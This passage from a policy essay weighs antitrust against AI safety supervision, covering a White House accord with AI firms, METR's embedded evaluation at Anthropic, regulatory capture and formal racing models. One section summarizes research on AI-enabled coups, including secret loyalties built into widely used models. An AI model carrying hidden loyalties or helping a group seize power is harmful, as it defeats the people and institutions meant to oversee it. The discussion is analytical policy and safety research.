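Officials from both parties disliked the idea of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors out. David Sacks complained that the fixed costs of safety rules could keep competitors out even without an exemption. An exemption would also let the established companies talk to one another.

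Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with anyone at a frontier developer who had a concern. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that AI companies didn't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

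Kanter is probably right about warnings and a well-designed test, but his view is less helpful on delays. A company has good reason to fix a fault that will hurt its own customers, but less reason to prevent harm to strangers if a competitor can profit by ignoring it. A safety law that applied to every developer could solve that problem without any agreement between them, so the need for government action does not show that developers need an antitrust exemption.

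In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies should receive special protection if they agreed to slow down. Most resist a formal exemption, and the most common view is that agency guidance would be enough. One expert points to a long history of industries writing anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thinks the developers have shown that their incentives do not protect the public, and wants regulation in advance. At least one would accept an exemption.

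In the most interesting answer, the author relies on the engineers' case and worries that even a flexible approach would invite agencies to trade off competition against safety, which they lack the expertise and perhaps the legal power to do. If safety could justify an anticompetitive agreement, companies would soon ask for the same treatment for other worthy aims. The author therefore prefers guidance, which an agency can withdraw more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

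Guidance protects companies less than an exemption would. It describes whom the agencies intend to sue, but private customers can still sue, and courts don't have to follow it, though they may find it persuasive. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, and the agencies later opened an inquiry into whether to issue new guidelines, so he may be more open to written guidance than his remark about moats implies.

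None of the officials offered a lawful way to delay models together, so someone who thinks a joint delay is essential would see their replies as a polite refusal.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally enforceable.

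The agreement fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers" of control that each company promised:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
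- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The outside auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so weak controls could get an excellent result from a careful audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also creates no common, government-appointed auditor and names no single testing method. Two companies could therefore give the same assurance based on very different tests.

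The board committee is a kind of forum by Bovens's definition, since it can question managers and may be able to dismiss them. But its members are directors of the company under examination, and the public learns only what the company or the auditor chooses to publish. Trump seemed content with this arrangement and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

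The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. Discussions of this kind worried the antitrust officials, and neither the Accord nor a president's signature exempts them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that tacit approval from officials gave no immunity to oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The meetings are probably lawful while the companies discuss how to monitor a model, but they would become much riskier if somebody suggested delaying a model's release.

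Customers, smaller developers and members of the public have no stated place at these meetings. Customers might later expect a company that didn't sign to meet standards it had no part in writing.

The Accord does have modest advantages. It says that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, and a company that has already hired an auditor will find it awkward to argue that auditing is impossible. It also gives the public a written promise to compare with what the companies do.

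### Who controls an embedded evaluator?

Anthropic went further than the Accord requires. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Instead, evaluators would see the information and tell the public what they concluded.

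Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, excluding customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It could require redactions, and METR could publicly object to them without revealing what they covered.

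The NRC's resident inspectors are a useful comparison, because they also work every day inside the company they assess:

| | Auditor under the Accord | METR at Anthropic | Resident inspector at a reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | The developer | Anthropic | The NRC |
| Who pays? | Presumably the developer | METR raises its own money; Anthropic provides offices and equipment | The NRC, largely from fees it charges the industry |
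| Who controls the information? | The developer | Anthropic, which gives wide access with some exclusions | The NRC, which can demand records |
| Who can overrule the assessor? | The developer | Anthropic, although it cannot veto the findings | The NRC |

METR looks fairly independent financially. It reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need a fee from any one developer. The example of the reactor inspectors shows that even industry funding need not undermine an inspector's independence if a public agency collects the money and the company cannot withhold it from an inspector it dislikes.

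The arrangement is weaker on selection, because Anthropic chose METR and can choose somebody else. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the arrangement began that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. Evaluators without such ties are hard to find, because few people know how to assess a frontier model and most of them know one another.

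Gyges's more serious complaint is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. But if a bank removes its supervisor, the regulator will soon respond, whereas Anthropic would only get some bad press for removing METR.

METR tested the arrangement on 5 November, when it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

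METR was able to say that this had happened and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a company quietly leaving things out of its own report, but readers still can't check the reasoning. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might therefore have read it differently.

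More developers would probably have made the redactions worse. Anthropic wanted to keep the evidence from its competitors, and each additional competitor is another reason for secrecy. A regulator with the legal power to inspect every developer could read the evidence without publishing it and compare the companies. METR could do the same only if every developer gave it access.

Some of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. CNA reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval before it publishes. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic said it might expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

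A good reason for some limits is that attackers could steal a developer's secrets from an evaluator who knows them. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

### Khan's case for supervision and break-up

Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, published the best-known anti-monopoly reply just after the Accord. She compared the Accord to the oversight schemes Meta set up for itself from about 2018. In her view, these mostly served to keep the government away, and jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers.

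Her programme begins with existing laws. People can sue a company that sells a defective product or behaves negligently, consumer protection law covers some failures to take precautions, and executives can be personally liable. She wants officials to use these laws immediately in response to the Hugging Face attack and similar breaches. Several judges have already allowed such suits against AI companies to proceed past the first stage.

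Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful without requiring a new agency or a licence. It works less well for the disasters that most worry Amodei, because a lawsuit comes after the damage is done and the company may be unable to pay for it. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit reflects only part of the harm it might do.

Khan therefore wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, "truly independent supervision", and breaking up the AI giants. The first two proposals would suit most people who work on AI safety. They also fit the accountability argument, under which someone outside the company must have the power to question it and act on the answers.

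But Khan wants a break-up even with supervision, because a dominant company may have a conflict of interest when it controls a critical technology, its inputs and its distribution. An inspector can look for abuses of that position, but separate ownership would remove much of the motive to commit them.

This is mainly a call for structural separation. If Google had to sell its cloud business and its chip designs, the number of frontier developers would not immediately change. Khan's programme could therefore leave the country with only a few frontier developers, each supervised and owning much less. A defender of the accountability argument could accept that result only by giving up the claim that supervision and public duties are enough.

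Her article also raises a problem for her own proposals. She describes a Congress distorted by money, courts that are lenient toward corporate lawbreaking, and an executive branch that has stopped enforcing the law against the rich. Such a government would struggle to supervise AI companies independently. It would also struggle to break them up, although it would have to succeed at that only once, rather than resist pressure every year as a supervisor must.

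### Amodei asks for legal duties

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he now outlined a law with five elements. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* gives the details:

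- risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, as well as before it sells one
- tests by government agencies or authorised outsiders, who could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk
- embedded evaluators
- a wait of 60 to 90 days, to stop a model from moving on to its own successor without human involvement
- power for regulators to stop the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards are not good enough

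This goes beyond the testing he had proposed in June, which focused on finished models. It also avoids most of the antitrust problem, for the reason Felstead gave. If a regulator orders five developers to wait, they need no agreement with one another and no exemption. Someone the developer had not hired would have the power to overrule it.

Anthropic also announced measures of its own. It postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model for capabilities research on the next one, moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment, and said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. A company can take all these steps alone without raising antitrust concerns. But the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the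 shortest one Anthropic recommends for all companies, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

Amodei believes that competition can spread such habits. When new recruits say they came to Anthropic because of a safety practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he's right, competition for staff makes developers safer, and having more developers need not be a hazard. But the evidence is his own recollection. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company trying to lead the industry towards better safety also encourages everyone else to build superintelligence faster.

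Others wanted Congress to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would not require an antitrust exemption or an agreement between companies, but officials would still have to decide which models it covered.

The new proposals address only half of Ferguson's complaint. They no longer depend on private agreements between competitors, but a newcomer would still have to pay for assessments, tests and evaluators. None of the five elements covers what a developer may charge, whom it must serve or which other businesses it may own, so Khan would have no reason to withdraw her demand for a break-up.

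## Whether the accountability argument evades the conflict

Critics could accuse the accountability argument of evading the conflict. They could say that it redefines the complaint against monopoly, after the fact, as only ever having been about a lack of supervision. They could say that it is self-defeating, because very large companies will overpower anyone who tries to supervise them. Or they could say that it merely moves the monopoly from private companies to a partnership between the state and the companies it favours.

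No prominent writer seems to have made the charge of redefinition, although it is an obvious reply for an opponent of monopoly. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the technology industry's power, comes closest to saying that the argument defeats itself. The institute wrote in 2023 that checks on AI "must start with confronting the concentration of power" in the industry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the charge about the state and its chosen companies.

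### Does the argument redefine the complaint?

People were complaining about unaccountable power long before AI companies needed a defence, which weakens the charge of redefinition. Roosevelt wanted to supervise the trusts in 1912, and Rahman was writing about accountability and private economic power years before ChatGPT. The anti-monopoly camp also discusses AI in these terms. In 2025 the AI Now Institute described the dispute over AI as "a fight about power, not progress" and looked for ways to rein in unaccountable power.

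The anti-monopoly camp has other complaints too. *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), a report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, blames the big technology companies for the decline of journalism, the abuse of smaller businesses and a threat to resilience from extreme concentration. Supervision could reduce the abuse, but it would do much less to reduce the threat to resilience.

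One way to test the charge is to ask whether someone would still object to a perfectly supervised monopoly. Brandeis would have, and for people who agree with him, the accountability argument does evade the conflict. Rahman might accept some large firms under strong enough public control, so the argument addresses more of his complaint. The Open Markets Institute falls somewhere between them, since it wants both to take cloud computing away from the largest platforms and to regulate it as a public utility.

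A defender of the argument would be inconsistent if they had demanded more firms on principle and then, once safety rules threatened to reduce the number, claimed that it had never mattered. But someone who had always preferred supervising firms to breaking them up would not be changing their position.

### Capture and the number of firms

The charge that the argument defeats itself is harder to answer, because it concerns what would happen after a government adopted the argument. NISO's *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report (Policy)* (2023) briefly summarizes the institute's work and lists its main strategies. One is to make companies demonstrate that they are not doing harm. Another is to notice when an industry has hollowed out a policy, and to change course.

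Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute and Georg Riekeles made a related argument in a November 2023 commentary for the European Policy Centre. They complained that the voluntary safety agreement at that month's Bletchley Park summit lacked enforcement, and that its emphasis on frontier models gave powerful companies a privileged place in the debate over their own regulation. But they asked for strict competition enforcement and strict public duties together, rather than waiting for the market to change before supervising it, and accepted that even a competitive market would have few providers. AI Now's 2023 position is therefore a clearer example of the view that market structure must change first.

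The Chicago economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of how companies overpower their regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices or limits on substitutes for its products, but above all it may want the government to keep out new competitors. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

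Having fewer firms can make this kind of influence easier to organise. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $100 million to an industry, and a campaign to obtain it costs $10 million. If the industry has 50 equal firms, each gains only $2 million from the rule, so none will pay for the campaign alone and each would like the others to pay. If it has five, each gains $20 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Concentration itself is therefore a reason to expect capture, even if officials are honest.

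The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think that people diagnose capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection they edited, they ask an accuser to do three things:

1. Explain what policy would have served the public.
2. Show that the actual policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

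By this stricter standard, the NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse keep running would count as capture only if the industry had caused the agency to weigh an owner's costs against safety.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the industry gets favours but the public still benefits overall. Only strong capture is a good reason to abolish a regulator. If capture is weak, a government may do better to change who appoints the officials, who pays them and who can challenge their decisions.

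Novak, the historian who traces utility regulation to the antimonopoly movement, argued in a chapter of the same collection that Americans worried about private interests corrupting public power long before Stigler wrote about it. He also argued that reformers designed regulatory commissions partly to guard against this corruption. But a design that resisted railway companies a century ago may not resist an AI company that employs most of the people who understand its product.

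Given Stigler's theory and the criticisms of it, the accountability argument therefore works only if the supervisor can resist the developers' influence. A government that wants few developers must show how its supervisor will do this, and cannot assume that having a law is enough.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The best-financed group, Leading the Future, reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025. Its largest backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Andreessen co-founded, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group wanted one national AI policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

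Anthropic backed the other side in February 2026, when it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta also set up its own political groups to influence state elections.

These sums are small for the companies, even though they are large for politics. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could spend $125 million every year and use only a quarter of 1% of that revenue. The spending would be an excellent investment if it persuaded a few legislators to weaken a rule that might delay the developer's products.

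By Carpenter and Moss's test, though, the spending shows that companies intended to influence policy and acted on that intention, but not that they succeeded. Much of the money also went towards limiting regulation, whereas Stigler mainly described industries that wanted more of it. An AI company might want light rules for itself and heavy rules for newcomers, but a campaign against state laws is evidence only of the first.

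The donors also provide mixed evidence that concentration is to blame. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so an industry with more small companies would still have had a rich lobby. But Anthropic could oppose the group backed by OpenAI's president because the industry had more than one wealthy developer. If there had been only one frontier developer, candidates who favoured safety rules would have had to find most of their money elsewhere.

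### When the government depends on a developer

A supervisor may hesitate to punish a company whose product the government uses. In February 2026 the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Secretary said he would designate the company a risk to the department's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

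The government could threaten Anthropic so easily partly because other companies sold similar models. Even so, it allowed up to six months to remove Claude from military systems. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the government might have had to choose between accepting the company's terms and losing the technology.

Having several suppliers makes a sanction more credible, but it does not ensure that officials use the sanction well. In this case the government was punishing Anthropic for keeping restrictions that many people would consider safeguards. A federal judge temporarily blocked the measures in March. Anthropic therefore needed protection from its customer, and a court that did not buy its models provided it.

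### Comparing one developer with another

Regulators can learn a great deal by comparing firms. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer showed how a regulator could control a local monopoly without knowing what its service ought to cost. Suppose four water companies in similar towns spend $40, $42, $44 and $60 per household. The regulator lets each company charge the average cost of the other three. The $60 company may charge only $42, so it must cut its costs or lose money. The $40 company may charge about $49 and keep the difference as profit.

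The regulator in this example doesn't have to discover why one company spends $60, because the other companies' costs show that the service can be provided for less. But each merger leaves the regulator with one fewer company to compare. Under British law, the authority that reviews mergers between water companies therefore considers whether a merger would make it harder for the regulator to compare those that remain. The FCC had no second national telephone system to compare with AT&T's.

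AI supervisors could use comparisons in a similar way. If four developers fix a dangerous flaw within three days and a fifth takes three weeks, supervisors have good reason to question the fifth. With only two developers, supervisors cannot easily tell whether one is slow or the other exceptionally fast. Two developers could also agree to share little and move slowly, which would be harder to arrange among five.

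Comparing developers on safety can show that one is worse than its competitors, but not that all of them are careless. If they all use the same faulty test, their matching results may falsely reassure a regulator.

Regulators have more developers to compare than the usual talk of five or six companies suggests, but many are outside their jurisdiction. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, gives a concentration index of about 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025. On the scale that competition authorities normally use, 10,000 is a monopoly and 490 corresponds to about 20 equal producers. The cloud market scored 1,410, which corresponds to about seven. The index for frontier models counts each developer's releases, so it does not measure how powerful or widely used the models are. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models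 in the paper's sample, and American ones released 68. An American regulator might study a Chinese model that anyone can download, but it could not inspect the company's records.

This weakens the third premise of the accountability argument, that a few developers are easier to supervise than many. Inspecting three companies takes less work than inspecting ten, but inspectors also learn less from each inspection.

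### A monopoly shared with the state

Andreessen fears a strong regulator that protects large companies from competition. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he warned that some chief executives wanted rules that would create a government-backed cartel, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden administration officials had said in meetings that May that AI would consist of two or three large companies working closely with the government. He said they told him not to bother funding AI start-ups.

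Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, disputed Andreessen's account when the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about it in March 2025. The account is also hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's advice in July 2024 against restricting open-weight models for the time being, since a plan to keep new companies out would have favored restrictions. An official may still have said something similar in private. But Andreessen invests in AI start-ups and finances campaigns over AI regulation, so his account is not good enough evidence of a plan.

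His concern does not depend on the meeting, and people with very different politics share it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites Doctorow and Horowitz for the warning that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. A licence that only three companies hold is valuable to them, and officials who can withdraw it have great influence over their behaviour, so each side has something to offer the other.

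Research on seizures of power describes a much worse outcome. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that someone who wants to seize a country normally needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers. Those people can refuse. Advanced AI might do enough of their work to make their refusal harmless. The report describes three ways in which this could happen:

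- A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- Someone secretly builds loyalty to themselves into a model that others then use widely, including in the army.
- A small group keeps the strongest capabilities for itself and uses them to plan, hack or develop weapons.

This is speculative, since nobody has attempted such a coup and current models might be unable to support one. But the argument depends as much on the number of developers as on the technology. If five developers have comparably strong models, four can refuse to help and might use their models to expose the plot. A president or chief executive who controls the only developer faces fewer people able to stop them.

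Hadshar and Davidson considered the extreme case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race between Western developers, but it would also concentrate power and might intensify the race with China. They tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be a mistake.

Some of the remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* are forms of supervision. Auditors would look for secret loyalties, companies would publish rules against helping with a coup, and several parts of government would have access to strong models. This suggests that the dangerous supervisor is a single official who directs the developers and answers to nobody outside the executive. Supervisors who report to a legislature, and whose orders a company can challenge in court, are less likely to become partners in a monopoly. Pettit's view that protectors also need checks leads to the same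 design.

### The racing model

Safety advocates have their own reason to want fewer developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

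The teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

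*s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as the number of teams, *n*, rises, because a team that probably would not have won anyway has less to lose by taking risks.

The original model has no regulator. Suppose one is added that can enforce a minimum safety level *m*. Each team then chooses *m* or *µ*/(*en*), whichever is higher. The number of teams stops mattering once *n* reaches *µ*/(*em*), because every team is then at the minimum and none may go lower. If *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, the chance of disaster is:

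| Teams | No minimum | Minimum of 0.6 | Minimum of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

With a minimum of 0.6, the number of teams stops mattering from the fourth team onwards, and with a minimum of 0.9, from the third.

This result poses a problem for the accountability argument. Having few teams makes the race much safer when there is no supervision, but with strict enough supervision ten teams are as safe as three. A government that can enforce the standard therefore does not need to reduce the number of developers. The case for few developers is strongest where supervision is weak, and the anti-monopoly camp also has the most to fear from a small number of developers there.

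### What the simple model leaves out

Even in the original model, more teams do not always make the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weaker teams take large risks. When capability matters enough, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team rarely wins against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams took fewer precautions when they knew more about capabilities. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms can keep adjusting their speed, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Each firm can threaten to resume racing if it sees the other do so, but this threat is weaker when a firm can hide its progress long enough to build a lead before its rival responds. A regulator might therefore want to know every developer's capabilities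 without immediately telling the developer's competitors.

The minimum safety level is the least realistic part of the calculation, because in the model it is the probability that the AI turns out safe, which no official can observe. A law can instead require tests, staff or spending, but developers may respond by taking more risk elsewhere.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how this could happen. In his main scenario, three developers put 50% of their computing power into research to make models more capable and 5% into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, developers take the extra computing power from customer services and also raise their research share to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If a common rule also limits the pace of all three developers' research, it falls to 4%.

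Gan finds that when developers race, the chance of catastrophe rises with their number, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast the risk, since Gan takes the 75% from a scenario written by the AI Futures Project. With a lower starting risk, the gap between racing and a common rule is much smaller. Still, the scenario suggests that a supervisor needs some control over speed as well as precautions. The White House Accord gives nobody that control.

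The anti-monopoly camp might prefer another way he describes to slow a race. If every developer published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead by working faster, and in his model all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish. A developer that releases its weights but keeps its best research private would still have a reason to race.

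Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, make a more direct case for having fewer firms. When more firms share a fixed amount of money, computing power and talent, they devote more of it to speed and less to safety. Past a certain number, they keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She suggested that governments might limit the number of competitors and give the remaining firms enough support to work on safety as well as speed.

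That is the ambitious version of the third premise, and a serious economic argument supports it. But the government would then have to control a few firms that it had protected from competition and helped to finance, which is what Stigler and Andreessen warn about. The same researchers see merit in a public project that puts safety first, which would add a developer to the race, but one with less reason to hurry.

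A laboratory experiment gives the racing models some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last choice. This is modest evidence, because people in an experiment have far less at stake than a company. But if companies that are behind act the same way, laws with lighter duties for smaller developers may be most lenient toward the companies most tempted to take risks.

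### If every developer can cause an accident

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which only the winner's precautions matter. But a developer that is losing the race can still let a dangerous model escape or fail to protect it from theft, so having more developers creates more chances of an accident, even if they all meet the same standard.

A simple illustration uses an invented risk. Suppose each supervised firm independently has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year. The chance that at least one of *n* firms fails is:

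1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each firm carries an independent 2% risk, the combined risk is 5.9% for three firms and 18.3% for ten. To make ten firms as safe as three, the regulator would have to reduce each firm's risk to about 0.6%. This is the best safety argument for having few developers, because it still applies when supervision works fairly well.

The calculation depends heavily on firms failing independently. If every firm uses the same flawed method and they all fail together, the chance of a failure is 2% however many firms there are. The risk might also depend on how much dangerous work the whole industry does, in which case ten small firms that together run as many risky experiments as three large ones may not have more accidents. With ten firms instead of three, each failure may also take down a tenth of the country's AI services rather than a third.

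Supervision could also weaken as the number of firms grows. An agency with 60 inspectors can send 20 to each of three firms but only six to each of ten. If the thinner inspection raised each firm's yearly risk of failure from 2% to 3%, the yearly chance of at least one failure among the ten would be 26%. A government could hire more inspectors, though people who can assess a frontier model are scarce. The studies of reactor ownership are mildly reassuring, since competition did not seem to make plants less safe where the same regulator remained in charge.

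A single careless developer outside supervision could undo much of the benefit of having few supervised developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. If one unsupervised firm has a 6% chance of failure, it adds about as much risk as three supervised firms at 2% each. Reducing the number of supervised developers would not make that firm safer, and some of their former staff might join it.

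### Which premises survive

The defenders' best reply is that a market of many unsupervised firms is not accountable either. Competition does not enable people harmed by a model to demand its developer's records. If ten companies each decide in private how much risk the public should bear, splitting them into twenty does not give the public a say.

Anti-monopoly advocates largely concede this. The Open Markets Institute wants to ban discrimination by powerful platforms, which requires an official who can detect and punish it. Its brief *AI and Market Concentration* calls for fair and transparent access to cloud computing under utility rules. Von Thun, Riekeles and Khan also want supervision alongside changes to the market. All of these programmes need a regulator that can resist large companies, so doubts about regulatory capture count against them too, though less heavily if the companies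 are smaller.

The first premise, that the harm of monopoly is unchecked power, is true only if it means that unchecked power is a large part of the harm rather than all of it. Even a well-supervised monopoly can leave its customers without an alternative when it breaks down, and one well-placed official may be able to take control of it.

The second premise, that supervision can check this power, holds only if the government meets certain conditions. Supervisors need funding that the companies cannot withhold, access to the evidence and sanctions they can realistically impose, and they must answer to courts that can restrain them. It also helps if supervisors can compare several firms and the government can turn to another supplier, but concentration makes both harder.

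The third premise, that a few developers are easier to supervise than many, is defensible only in a modest form. Governments should supervise the few frontier developers that exist, and can probably inspect them more thoroughly than they could inspect dozens. But this does not justify deliberately reducing their number, because the remaining firms could lobby together more easily and would be harder to replace.

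The accountability argument therefore evades the conflict mainly when someone makes it before strong supervision exists. A government that already has a strong supervisor can reasonably say it has answered part of the complaint about monopoly. But a company does not answer that complaint by asking to merge now in return for supervision that Congress may create later.
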